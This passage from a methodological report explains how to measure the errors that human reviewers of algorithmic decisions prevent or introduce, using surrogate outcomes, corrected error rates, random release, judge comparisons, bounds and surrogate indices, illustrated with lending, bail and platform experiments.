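Even a count that leaves out technical violations relies on arrests or convictions, which aren't the same as crimes. Police never hear about many crimes and fail to solve others, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. Rose's court records contain nearly every arrest in North Carolina, but they still omit crimes that nobody reported.

Rose points out that police may also watch black probationers more closely. If so, their crimes are more likely than other people's to lead to an arrest, and the gap between 31% and 56% understates how much worse the rules worked for black probationers.

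Arrests also vary in seriousness. The most common offence for which police arrested North Carolina probationers was a minor misdemeanour, and most of the extra arrests after the reform did not lead to prison. A release that ends in an arrest for simple drug possession is a different kind of mistake from one that ends in a killing, so comparing two ways of deciding by arrest rate alone can miss an important difference between them.

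Convictions exclude many wrongful or trivial arrests, but they take longer and miss crimes that prosecutors drop or that officials handle through revocation. If a parole board sends a burglar back to prison for absconding and nobody prosecutes the burglary, he has no new conviction. Strict supervision could therefore lower the conviction rate without preventing any crime. Ending supervision in Kansas should then have raised convictions, because it removed revocation as an alternative to prosecution. But Sakoda found no increase in returns to prison for new convictions, which strengthens the case that most of the earlier revocations had not been preventing serious crimes.

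## How many errors did human review prevent, judged by a surrogate?

Some borrowers who will eventually default pay on time for years, and some who miss early payments recover. Counting early defaults therefore gives the wrong number of errors prevented. An evaluator who knows how often the surrogate is wrong in each direction can correct the count.

In an invented example, a lender's reviewers would overturn 1,000 of the software's loan approvals. The lender picks 500 at random and makes those loans anyway, while the reviewers block the other 500. Of the 500 borrowers who get loans, 60 go into early payment default. Because the lender chose at random, we'd expect about 60 of the blocked borrowers to have defaulted early too if they had received loans. Naively, we'd conclude that review prevented about 60 errors among the blocked loans and introduced about 440.

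### Correcting the count

An approval was wrong if the borrower would eventually default, whether early or late. Say the lender's older records show that early default catches 30% of eventual defaulters, which is the surrogate's sensitivity. It also occurs among 2% of good borrowers, who miss some payments and then recover. That is the false positive rate. The early defaults therefore come from two groups:

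observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The observed rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%, so the true rate of bad loans is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or 35.7%. Among the 500 blocked loans, review prevented about 179 errors and refused about 321 good loans. These counts match the observed 60, since 30% of the 179 bad loans is about 54 and 2% of the 321 good ones is about 6.

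Even after the correction, review introduced more errors than it prevented, but the correction can change whether review is worthwhile when one kind of error costs more than the other. If a default costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good borrower, review loses money by the naive count, since 60 × 5 = 300 is less than 440. By the corrected count it saves money, since 179 × 5 = 895 is far more than 321.

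Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain when it fails in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the surrogate is equally common among good and bad cases, so it carries no information and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. In the loan example, assuming a sensitivity of 10% would put the true rate at 125%.

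### How uncertain is the corrected number?

The 30% is itself an estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed sensitivity | True error rate | Errors prevented | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26.3% | 132 | 368 |
| 30% | 35.7% | 179 | 321 |
| 20% | 55.6% | 278 | 222 |

At a sensitivity of 20%, review prevents more errors than it introduces, even though the loans are the same. The top and bottom rows differ by 146 errors. That gap is wider than the 95% range due to chance in who happened to default early, which runs from roughly 125 to 235 errors prevented. Releasing ten times as many loans would shrink the chance error by about two thirds, but it would not help determine whether the sensitivity is 20% or 40%.

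Edwards and colleagues give a formula that adds the uncertainty in the error rates to the ordinary sampling error. If the lender estimated its 30% from 100 old loans that defaulted and its 2% from 1,000 that borrowers repaid, the range widens to roughly 100 to 260.

The false positive rate matters more when the final outcome is rare. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which researchers had estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

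An evaluator may not need to know the sensitivity precisely. *Ground(less) Truth* recommends sensitivity analysis, which tests how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. (The name is unrelated to a surrogate's sensitivity.) In the loan example, if all errors count equally, review is worthwhile only if early default identifies fewer than 22% of eventual defaulters. If a default costs five times as much as a lost good loan, review is worthwhile at any sensitivity below 62%. A lender with those costs that is confident the sensitivity lies between 20% and 40% can therefore keep its reviewers, even though it can't say how many errors they prevent.

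### When reviewers pick unusual cases

The lender took its 30% from all its old loans, but reviewers overturn approvals when they find particular problems. Early default detects some of these problems much better than others. In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, early default caught 75% of eventual defaulters with invented incomes but only about 10% of other eventual defaulters.

Suppose the reviewers are mainly good at spotting invented incomes, and early default identifies 60% of the eventual defaulters among the loans they overturn. With 60 early defaults among the 500 blocked loans, 17% of the overturned approvals were wrong, so review prevented 86 errors. If the reviewers instead look for applicants without savings, and early default identifies only 15% of the eventual defaulters, the same 60 early defaults imply that 77% of the overturned approvals were wrong and review prevented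 385 errors. An evaluator who used the whole population's 30% detection rate would estimate 179 prevented errors in both cases, about twice the correct number in the first and less than half in the second.

Statisticians call this differential measurement error, because the surrogate's error rates differ between the cases being compared. It can also distort comparisons between groups of applicants. Suppose the 500 released loans went to 250 salaried and 250 self-employed borrowers, with 30 early defaults in each group. An evaluator who assumed a sensitivity of 30% for everyone would conclude that reviewers were equally accurate in both groups. But if the sensitivity is 40% for salaried borrowers and 20% for the self-employed, reviewers were right to overturn 26% of the approvals in the first group and 56% in the second. The evaluator would miss that reviewers wrongly refused about three quarters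 of the salaried applicants they turned down. Edwards and colleagues recommend applying the formula separately to each group, using its own error rates.

The decision can also change a surrogate's error rates. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data on a US care programme for high-risk patients, in which an algorithm had used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Across all patients, cost had a false positive rate of 37% and missed 38% of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, it had a false positive rate of 64% and missed only 13% of those with high need. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer medical supervision raised enrolled patients' costs, whatever their need.

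Differences this large can make the correction useless. If 70% of enrolled patients had high costs, the formula would estimate the share with high need at 132% using the overall error rates and 26% using the rates for enrolled patients. A lender could cause a similar problem by watching its 500 released loans more closely than usual. If staff phone the borrowers before each payment is due, fewer of the bad loans will default early, and the old 30% will no longer apply.

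#### Finding the right error rates

To find the formula's two unknown error rates, an evaluator needs two known points, which Guerdan and colleagues call anchors. In a group with no risk of the final outcome, every positive surrogate result is false, so the share of positive results is the false positive rate. In a group certain to have the final outcome, that share is the sensitivity. The third kind of anchor is a known average rate of the final outcome. If early default occurs on 4.8% of all loans, 10% eventually default, and the false positive rate is 2%, then the sensitivity must be (0.048 − 0.02 × 0.90) / 0.10, or 30%.

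Anchors can still give poor estimates. In simulated data that met the assumptions exactly, Guerdan and colleagues' corrected prediction model was right 73% to 75% of the time when it used the true error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it used estimates of them. And an anchor taken from all loans gives the error rates for all loans, not for the loans that reviewers overturn.

The lender's best source of evidence is an earlier batch of overturned loans that it granted at random and followed to the end. Until it has one, it can at least check the reviewers against a second early outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* calls a similar check on prediction models "outcome cross-validation". If the reviewers' refusals also look right when judged by missed card payments, the lender has some reassurance, though both measures could miss the same late defaults.

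### Letting a random sample through

The loan example depends on the lender making 500 loans that its reviewers wanted to refuse. Random release is the most direct way to learn what overturned decisions would have led to, and it needs few assumptions. The released cases must be chosen at random, and staff must then treat them as they would have without review.

At the corrected rate, about 179 of the 500 borrowers whose loans are released will default, and some may lose their homes. The lender could have prevented these defaults by following its reviewers' advice. Releasing only 100 loans would lower the expected number of defaults to 36, but the 35.7% estimate would then have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way from chance alone. But the lender also expects to refuse about 321 good borrowers in the blocked half, and it would never find this out without the experiment.

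*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied a digital lender in Nigeria that approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. After an average of three months, these applicants reported substantially higher well-being. Refusing a good borrower can therefore cause harm that a count of defaults doesn't include. The study was preregistered and had approval from a university ethics committee.

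*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a more cautious approach by a lender near Manila. A scoring model classed applicants as creditworthy, uncreditworthy or marginal, and only the marginal ones entered the lottery. The loans ran for just three months, at an annualised interest rate of 60%. This design limits the harm, but the lender learns nothing about the applicants it was most sure of refusing. If reviewers overturn mainly the worst approvals, a lottery among marginal applicants will underestimate how many errors the reviewers prevent.

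Whether random release is acceptable depends on which way the reviewer wants to change the decision. If a radiologist wants to dismiss an AI program's recall but the clinic recalls the woman anyway, the woman has some extra imaging and worry. If the radiologist wants to recall a woman whom the program has cleared, randomly sending her home could lead to her death. Randomly freeing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous is also hard to defend, because the possible victims have not agreed to take part.

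### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Many organisations already run something close to an experiment, because they assign cases to reviewers by chance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case with no outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another.

Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned 1,000 of the software's approvals. The lenient reviewer blocks 100, and 70 of the remaining 900 loans default early. The strict reviewer blocks 300, and 46 of the remaining 700 default early. If the strict reviewer blocks every loan the lenient one would block, plus 200 more, those 200 loans account for the difference of 24 early defaults, which is again a rate of 12%. The correction formula again gives a true error rate of 35.7%.

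The calculation fails if the reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness. A strict but careless reviewer might block 250 sound loans while letting through bad ones that her colleague would have caught. The difference of 24 would then reflect both her extra caution and her mistakes. Even when the method works, it covers only cases the reviewers disagree on, so it leaves out the 100 loans that both would block.

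*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids assuming equal skill. It studies 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city, with the same 62 bail judges that *Man and machine* describes. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case closed.

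The court assigned judges by shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues plotted the share of defendants released against the share of released defendants who then committed misconduct. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to where a judge would release everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants had been released, including those whom judges detained. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

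#### Errors prevented and introduced by 62 judges

We can use these figures to roughly count errors per 1,000 defendants, where an error means releasing someone who then commits misconduct or detaining someone who would not have committed any.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judges' decisions | Algorithm's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 830 | 840 |
| Released, then misconduct | 132 | 116 |
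| Detained, but no misconduct if released | 155 | 129 |
| Total errors | 287 | 245 |

The judges made about 42 more errors per 1,000 defendants than the algorithm would have made alone. They overrode about 180 recommendations per 1,000, and each override either prevented an error or introduced one. So the overrides prevented about 69 errors and introduced about 111. Given the margin of error on the 13.8% alone, the net increase could be anywhere from about 15 to 70 errors.

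Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges weren't blamed simply for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. On average, the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the standard error on the second figure is 14 points. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone.

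The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for noise). In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. Some reviewers therefore prevent more errors than they introduce, which a single figure for the whole court doesn't show, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

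The result depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data, but most judges released a large share of defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far. Angelova and colleagues also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption least favourable to the algorithm, that all the remaining defendants would have gone on to misconduct. Even then, 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes.

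Two features of the outcome data could still make the judges look worse than they were. A defendant who couldn't pay bail counts as detained, even if the judge expected him to pay and go home. A crime also doesn't count as misconduct if it never leads to an arrest. If judges detained people whose likely offences often go unreported, such as domestic violence, some of the errors they prevented would look like errors they introduced. This is again differential measurement error, which similar results for different kinds of arrest can't rule out.

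In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judge beat the formula on two measures. The two studies need not conflict, because Dane County used a different algorithm, which was often harsher than the judge, and its judge may have resembled the better 10% of judges in the other city. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at overriding it correctly.

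Comparing judges exposes no defendant to extra risk, because the court already assigns judges by shift. But the comparison relies on the court treating similar defendants differently. Once a court knows that some judges detain harmless people more often than others, it can hardly leave the system unchanged just to get better data.

### When neither method is possible

If reviewers choose their own cases and nobody will allow random release, an evaluator can look for an outcome recorded elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this for rejected mortgage applicants. Many of them had other debts, such as car loans, and their credit reports show whether they defaulted on those. Among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on other loans were highly correlated with mortgage defaults. The method assumes that this correlation also holds for rejected applicants, and it can't show whether the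 mortgage itself would have pushed them into default. It also requires access to the financial records of people who never became the lender's customers.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomized whether teams deciding on investigations could see an algorithm's risk score in 4,681 cases. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but the researchers judged the teams by later hospital visits for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment. Hospitals record these visits whether or not a caseworker investigates the family. The visits fell when teams could see the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families. Because the researchers used a different outcome from the one the algorithm predicted, teams couldn't look good just by agreeing with the score. The experiment shows that the algorithm helped the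 workers, but not how many of the algorithm's errors the workers prevented, because the algorithm didn't decide alone in any group.

Without any such record, the evaluator can only calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid making these bounds wider than necessary. Suppose software refuses 2,000 of 10,000 loan applications, and reviewers agree with those refusals and block another 1,000 loans. Nobody sees the outcomes of these 3,000 applications. If the evaluator calculates separate bounds on the errors made with and without review, then subtracts one from the other, the resulting range is 6,000 errors wide. But the 2,000 applications refused either way can't affect the difference. Leaving them out narrows the range to 2,000 errors, because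 review could have prevented at most 1,000 errors or added at most 1,000.

That range is still useless, because it runs from the reviewers always being wrong to their always being right. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how much the reviewers knew that the records don't show. For example, if similar loans that went ahead had a 10% default rate, the evaluator might assume a rate of between 10% and 40% for the blocked loans. Review would then have prevented between 100 and 400 errors and introduced between 600 and 900, a net increase in errors. The data can't confirm the upper limit of 40%, and a reviewer with excellent private information would exceed it. Angelova and colleagues found that with no such assumption, and without using the chance assignment of judges, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

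Computing bounds puts nobody at risk during the evaluation, so it is the easiest method to defend to an ethics committee. But if the bounds are too wide to support a conclusion, the lender will probably leave its review process unchanged, and reviewers will keep turning away any good borrowers they now wrongly refuse.

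## Can several early outcomes be combined to forecast the final one?

Early default reveals only some of the loans that will go bad, but six months after making a loan, a lender knows more about the borrower than whether the payments arrived. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into a single forecast of the final one. They call this forecast a surrogate index, and it takes three steps:

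1. Take old cases that have reached their final outcome, and fit a model that predicts this outcome from the early ones.
2. Use the model to forecast the final outcome of each new case from its early outcomes.
3. Average the forecasts under each policy, and subtract one average from the other.

The old records don't have to show which policy handled each case, so a lender can use loans from before it had any reviewers.

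Suppose the software would approve 10,000 loans. The lender picks 5,000 at random and makes them straight away, and sends the other 5,000 to reviewers, who block 500. After six months, the lender checks each borrower for three warning signs: a missed first payment, much larger card balances than before, and a failure to keep answering the lender's calls. In the old records, 4% of borrowers with none of these signs eventually defaulted, and each sign added to the risk.

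| | Risk of default | Software alone | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans made | 4% | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Missed first payment | +20 points | 200 | 100 |
| Card balances grew | +10 points | 1,000 | 800 |
| Lost contact | +15 points | 160 | 60 |
| **Forecast defaults** | | **364** | **289** |

The forecast for the software alone is 5,000 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.10 + 160 × 0.15, or 364 defaults. With review, it is 289. Because loans were randomly assigned to review, the difference of 75 estimates how many of the 500 blocked loans would have defaulted. By this forecast, review prevented 75 errors but introduced 425 by blocking loans that would have been repaid.

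Using several early outcomes helps when a policy changes one of them without changing much else. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, the people who clicked on them often went on to buy, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website should be less wrong about sales. For the lender, a reminder call before the first payment could have the same effect as clickbait. If the call halves the number of missed first payments and changes nothing else, the index wrongly forecasts 20 fewer defaults. A forecast from missed payments alone would probably be further off, because it would give them more weight. (Borrowers who miss a payment often show the other signs too.)

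If a lender has hundreds of early measurements, an ordinary regression would pick up chance patterns in them. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) treat such measurements as noisy readings of fewer underlying conditions. They propose regularised regression, which shrinks the weight given to each measurement to limit the influence of noise.

### What the index assumes

As in Prentice's criterion, let X be the policy, S the early outcomes (now several of them) and T the final outcome. Let C be what the lender knew about the applicant beforehand, and let G indicate whether a case belongs to the old records or the new comparison. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

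Unconfounded assignment means that the two policies receive comparable cases:

X ⊥ (S(1), S(2), T(1), T(2)) | C, in the new cases

S(1) and T(1) are the outcomes a case would have under the software alone, and S(2) and T(2) are its outcomes with review. Random assignment guarantees that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case is reviewed is unrelated to these outcomes. This assumption fails if staff send reviewers loans that worry them for reasons not on file.

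Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early outcomes together:

X ⊥ T | S, C, in the new cases

For an index of early results to capture a policy's full effect on defaults, borrowers with the same background and early results must have the same risk of default whichever policy is used. Suppose reviewers also catch inflated appraisals, which lowers the risk of default but doesn't change the early results. The index would miss this benefit.

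Comparability means that the same early results imply the same risk in the new cases as in the old ones:

G ⊥ T | S, C

The old records must also include cases like all the new ones. Comparability is the hardest assumption to defend in lending, because a downturn could make forecasts from early outcomes inaccurate, much as one did with Kiefer and Mayock's forecasts from application data. Such errors don't always lead to the wrong choice of policy. If the index underestimates defaults by a third both with and without review, it also underestimates the difference by a third, but the policy with fewer defaults still has the lower forecast.

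Actions taken after the early outcomes were recorded can also distort the forecast, as *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains. Suppose the lender used to offer payment plans to borrowers who stayed in touch, and the plans prevented many defaults. The model would attribute the plans' benefit to staying in touch. If a new policy improved contact but the lender no longer offered plans, the index would overestimate how much the policy reduces defaults.

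The data used to build the index can't show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because no case has both a recorded policy and a final outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the only assumption such data could contradict is that the old cases cover the new ones. The only real test of the others is to compare the forecast with the final results of a completed experiment.

### Tests against completed experiments

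Athey and colleagues tested an index of combined early outcomes on GAIN, a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and forecast them with an index built from the other three sites. With six quarters of early data, the forecast came close to the actual effect over nine years. The standard error for the effect on employment was 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because a forecast leaves out the chance events that later affect each person. The researchers suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests for future evaluations of similar programmes.

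Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise with nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The index tended to underestimate positive long-term effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Bernard, Lee and Wang suggest that the early outcomes missed some of the programmes' effects, and that errors in the prediction model added to the bias. The index's estimates were more precise than those from the real outcomes, with standard errors about half as large.

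A narrow confidence interval can be misleading if the early outcomes hardly predict the final one. The model then gives every case nearly the same forecast, so the two policies' average forecasts will be close together with a narrow interval, even if one policy is much better.

#### Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test, which used 200 experiments on the algorithms that personalise Netflix. The experiments had 1,098 test arms, each a group of members who received a changed version. The final outcome was a member's daily average on a given measure over 63 days, and the index forecast it from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. The forecast and the measured 63-day outcome gave the same result about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect.

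The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the results at 63 days weren't significant, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% also looks a little too high, since the index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, which implies that the two methods disagreed in at least 7.5%. Some agreement is guaranteed because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used for the forecast.

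For a company deciding what to launch, the significant improvements matter most. For these, the index had 65% recall and 79% precision, as the main text makes clear, although the paper's abstract appears to give both figures as recall. Suppose that 100 changes show a significant improvement after 63 days. A company using the index would have launched 65 of them and missed 35. Those 65 would make up 79% of its launches, so it would also have launched about 17 changes without a significant improvement. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

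Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements. Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements, and two-week tests could in principle allow four times as many experiments as two-month tests.

#### The Boston Globe

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used an index to decide which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In the first of two experiments, they cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 subscribers. The index combined what subscribers paid and read over six months to forecast later revenue. Once they had 18 months of actual revenue data, they compared three ways of choosing whom to target.

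| Basis for choosing | Result over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Index, using two to six months of data | Clearly better than no discounts |
| Raw revenue, first one to six months | Not clearly better than no discounts |
| Actual 18-month revenue | $8 more per subscriber than the six-month index (95% confidence interval $5 less to $24 more) |

Raw early revenue is a poor guide here because the discount costs up to $15.52 per subscriber within eight weeks, while the benefit of keeping someone who would have cancelled builds up over many months. Using an index based on one month of data to choose discounts didn't clearly beat offering none, because the discount hadn't yet ended. The index probably did better than raw revenue, but the comparisons with no discounts don't test that directly.

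Choosing treatments by the index gave the same result as choosing them by actual revenue for 72% of subscribers. Yang and colleagues point out that targeting is less demanding than measuring an effect, because the index only has to get the effect's direction right for each kind of subscriber. The same would apply to a lender deciding which loans to send to reviewers, but to know how many errors the reviewers prevent, the lender would also need the size of the effect.

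### What online platforms have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reported on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects seldom change direction between the short and long run. When they do, the cause is often a change in content quality, aggressive charging in games or a change in prices.

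In two Facebook experiments, the early result favoured the version that users ended up using less. In the first, Facebook removed some of the quality rules from the formula that ranks posts for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements mattered most. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In the second, Facebook stopped sending some users its less relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

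An effect can also keep its direction but grow enough to change the right decision. At Pandora, a music-streaming service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Extra advertising that earns $3 per listener and costs $2 in lost listening at two months would lose money if that cost more than doubled. Estimates of Pandora's long-term effects based on ordinary user records instead of the experiment were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

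Participants found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, which uses an early reading of the final measure, such as first-week visits to predict visits over six months. Managers also trust this forecast more because they can see why it changed. But participants judged forecasts mainly by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, and matching the decision is easier than getting the size of the effect right.

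Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. Even a few such experiments can show how well an index forecasts the final outcome, but only for changes similar to the ones tested, since an index that works for notifications may fail for rankings. A platform with many long experiments can also use them, instead of user records, to learn how early effects relate to late ones. It needs at least as many experiments as the index has early outcomes.

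Even then, a group that happens to include more heavy users will be ahead on both the early and late outcomes, which creates a false link between the early and late effects. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

These conclusions rest mostly on professional judgement. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so long-running experiments provide less evidence about harmful changes.

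### Hidden causes and the proximal surrogate index

Bibaut and colleagues warn that the index overestimates long-term effects when a hidden cause affects both the early and the final outcomes. For example, borrowers with secure jobs are more likely to make both their early and later payments on time, so old records exaggerate the effect of early on-time payments on later ones.

The bias can also go the other way, as *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows with data from Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Trainees earn less at first because they are in class instead of at work. In ordinary records, low early earnings are often a sign of low ability, which also lowers later earnings. The standard index therefore predicts lower later earnings from the trainees' temporary drop and underestimates the benefit of training.

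Hung and Chen's method allows for a hidden cause, U, if the evaluator has two indirect measures of it, called proxies. Surrogacy then only has to hold among people with the same U:

X ⊥ T | S, C, U

One proxy, W, must be available in both the old and the new cases. A test score from before the training might work if it's related to the policy and the early outcomes only through ability. The other proxy, Z, is needed only in the old cases. It could be a survey of motivation after training, if it has no further link to later earnings once we know a person's early earnings and ability.

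The method looks for a forecasting formula h that satisfies

E[T | Z, S, C] = E[h(W, S, C) | Z, S, C], in the old cases

Among people with the same background and early earnings, Z can be related to later earnings only through ability. The equation uses that relationship to find the weight W needs to make up for the missing measure of ability. Adding W and Z to the standard index wouldn't do this, because each is only a rough measure of ability.

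Hung and Chen randomly split the Job Corps trial in two. They hid the final outcomes in one half and the treatment in the other, and then forecast the programme's fourth-year effects. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Weekly earnings | Share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | +$15.30 (5.49) | +2.87 points (1.14) |
| Standard index | +$7.05 (3.70) | +0.80 points (0.67) |
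| Standard index with both proxies added | +$7.30 (3.69) | +0.84 points (0.67) |
| Proximal index | +$16.43 (7.92) | +3.50 points (1.96) |

The proximal index came much closer to the truth, but its standard errors were larger than those from the actual outcomes. A rough 95% confidence interval for its earnings estimate runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate of $7.05. The random split also guaranteed comparability, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with old records from a different place or time.

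The method replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with several others that are also hard to check. The policy must still affect the final outcome only through the early outcomes. The proxies must capture enough about the hidden cause, and W must reflect it in the same way in the old and new cases. In the Job Corps test, W was a high-school equivalency certificate and Z was whether English was a person's first language. Employers might pay native speakers more regardless of their ability or earlier earnings, which would violate the assumption about Z. A lender would have the same difficulty finding, say, a measure of job security that has no other link to early payments.

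### From streaming services to medicine, credit and justice

The platform results apply best where the final outcome is frequent, arrives within months and has an obvious early version. Netflix, for example, can measure viewing on day 14 and again on day 63. Sigerson and colleagues list rare, one-off events, such as travel bookings, among the cases where the simple early measure can fail. Deaths from cancer, mortgage defaults and violent crimes are also rare, one-off events, and death from breast cancer has no smaller, earlier version to measure.

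The forecasts in these tests also covered fairly short periods relative to the early data. The final outcome was measured over a period 4.5 times as long as the early data covered at Netflix, three times as long at *The Boston Globe* and six times as long in the GAIN experiment. Forecasting the outcome of a thirty-year mortgage from its first six months would involve a period sixty times as long as the early data covered.

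The rarity of reversals on platforms isn't much reassurance about human review. Like Facebook's quality rules, human review gives up something immediately, such as a few loans or some speed, in the hope of a later benefit. An early measure that includes the loss but not the benefit would make review look worse than it is.

Medicine has too few long experiments to learn an index from. Even large platforms, which each run more than 10,000 experiments a year, often lack enough long ones. The largest collection of cancer screening trials has 57, only one of which compared two ways of reading the same kind of sample. An index for AI-supported mammography would have to come mainly from patient records, where a hidden cause could affect both the early outcomes and survival. For example, women who look after their health may attend screening more regularly, have smaller tumours when doctors find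 them, and live longer for other reasons. A health service also can't run 53% more trials to make up for missed improvements.

A reviewer checks a loan once, but a woman returns for screening every few years, so the screening policy continues to affect her after the early outcomes are measured, which violates surrogacy. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a method for policies that continue like this, and reports that it outperformed existing methods in two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. The method would still need testing on outcomes as slow and rare as cancer deaths.

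Credit is the most promising of the three fields, at least for short loans. A lender whose loans last three months can follow many randomised comparisons to the end and learn which early outcomes predict the final one. Mortgages last so long that records of completed loans will usually come from different economic conditions.

In criminal justice, the old records are a particular weakness. When someone's release is revoked, the records can't show whether they would have committed a crime later, so the model must learn from the people who stayed free. The number of recorded violations also depends on how closely officers watch people, so an index from a strict district could give the wrong forecast in a lenient one, even if it worked well where it was built.

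## What happens when review is optimised against the surrogate?

A lender can count early defaults to see how well its reviewers are doing, which doesn't by itself change how anyone decides. It can also make early default a target by paying reviewers a bonus when few of the loans they approve default early, training software to predict early default, or refusing every applicant whose predicted risk is above 5%. These uses reward anything that lowers the early default rate, whether or not it also lowers losses. Goodhart's law describes this risk: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

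A lender's old records show how early default was linked to losses when nobody's pay depended on early default. Paying reviewers a bonus for on-time first payments is a change of policy, so Prentice's criterion has to hold for that change too, and often it won't. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, phoning borrowers before their first payment prevented 40 missed payments but no losses. A reviewer probably wouldn't bother with those calls without the bonus, but would phone everybody to earn it.

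### How a target weakens the link

Selection alone can be enough. Suppose 3,000 people apply to a lender that has money for only 1,000 loans.

| Applicants | Number | Would default early | Would default eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, few savings | 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Some savings, job about to end | 1,000 | 10 | 150 |
| Deep in debt | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

Among 1,000 loan applicants picked at random, about 47 would default early and 170 eventually. If everyone who defaults early also defaults eventually, only 13% of the others do, so early default is a good warning sign. When software trained to minimise early default picks the 1,000 applicants instead, it chooses the people whose savings will cover the first few payments. Early defaults fall by 79%, to 10, but eventual defaults fall by only 12%, to 150. Lending to the people with steady jobs would have led to 60 eventual defaults.

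The software in this example selected people whose early payments made them look safer than they were, even though nobody cheated or changed their behaviour. Choosing discounts by early revenue failed *The Boston Globe* for a related reason, since early revenue made discounts look worse than they were.

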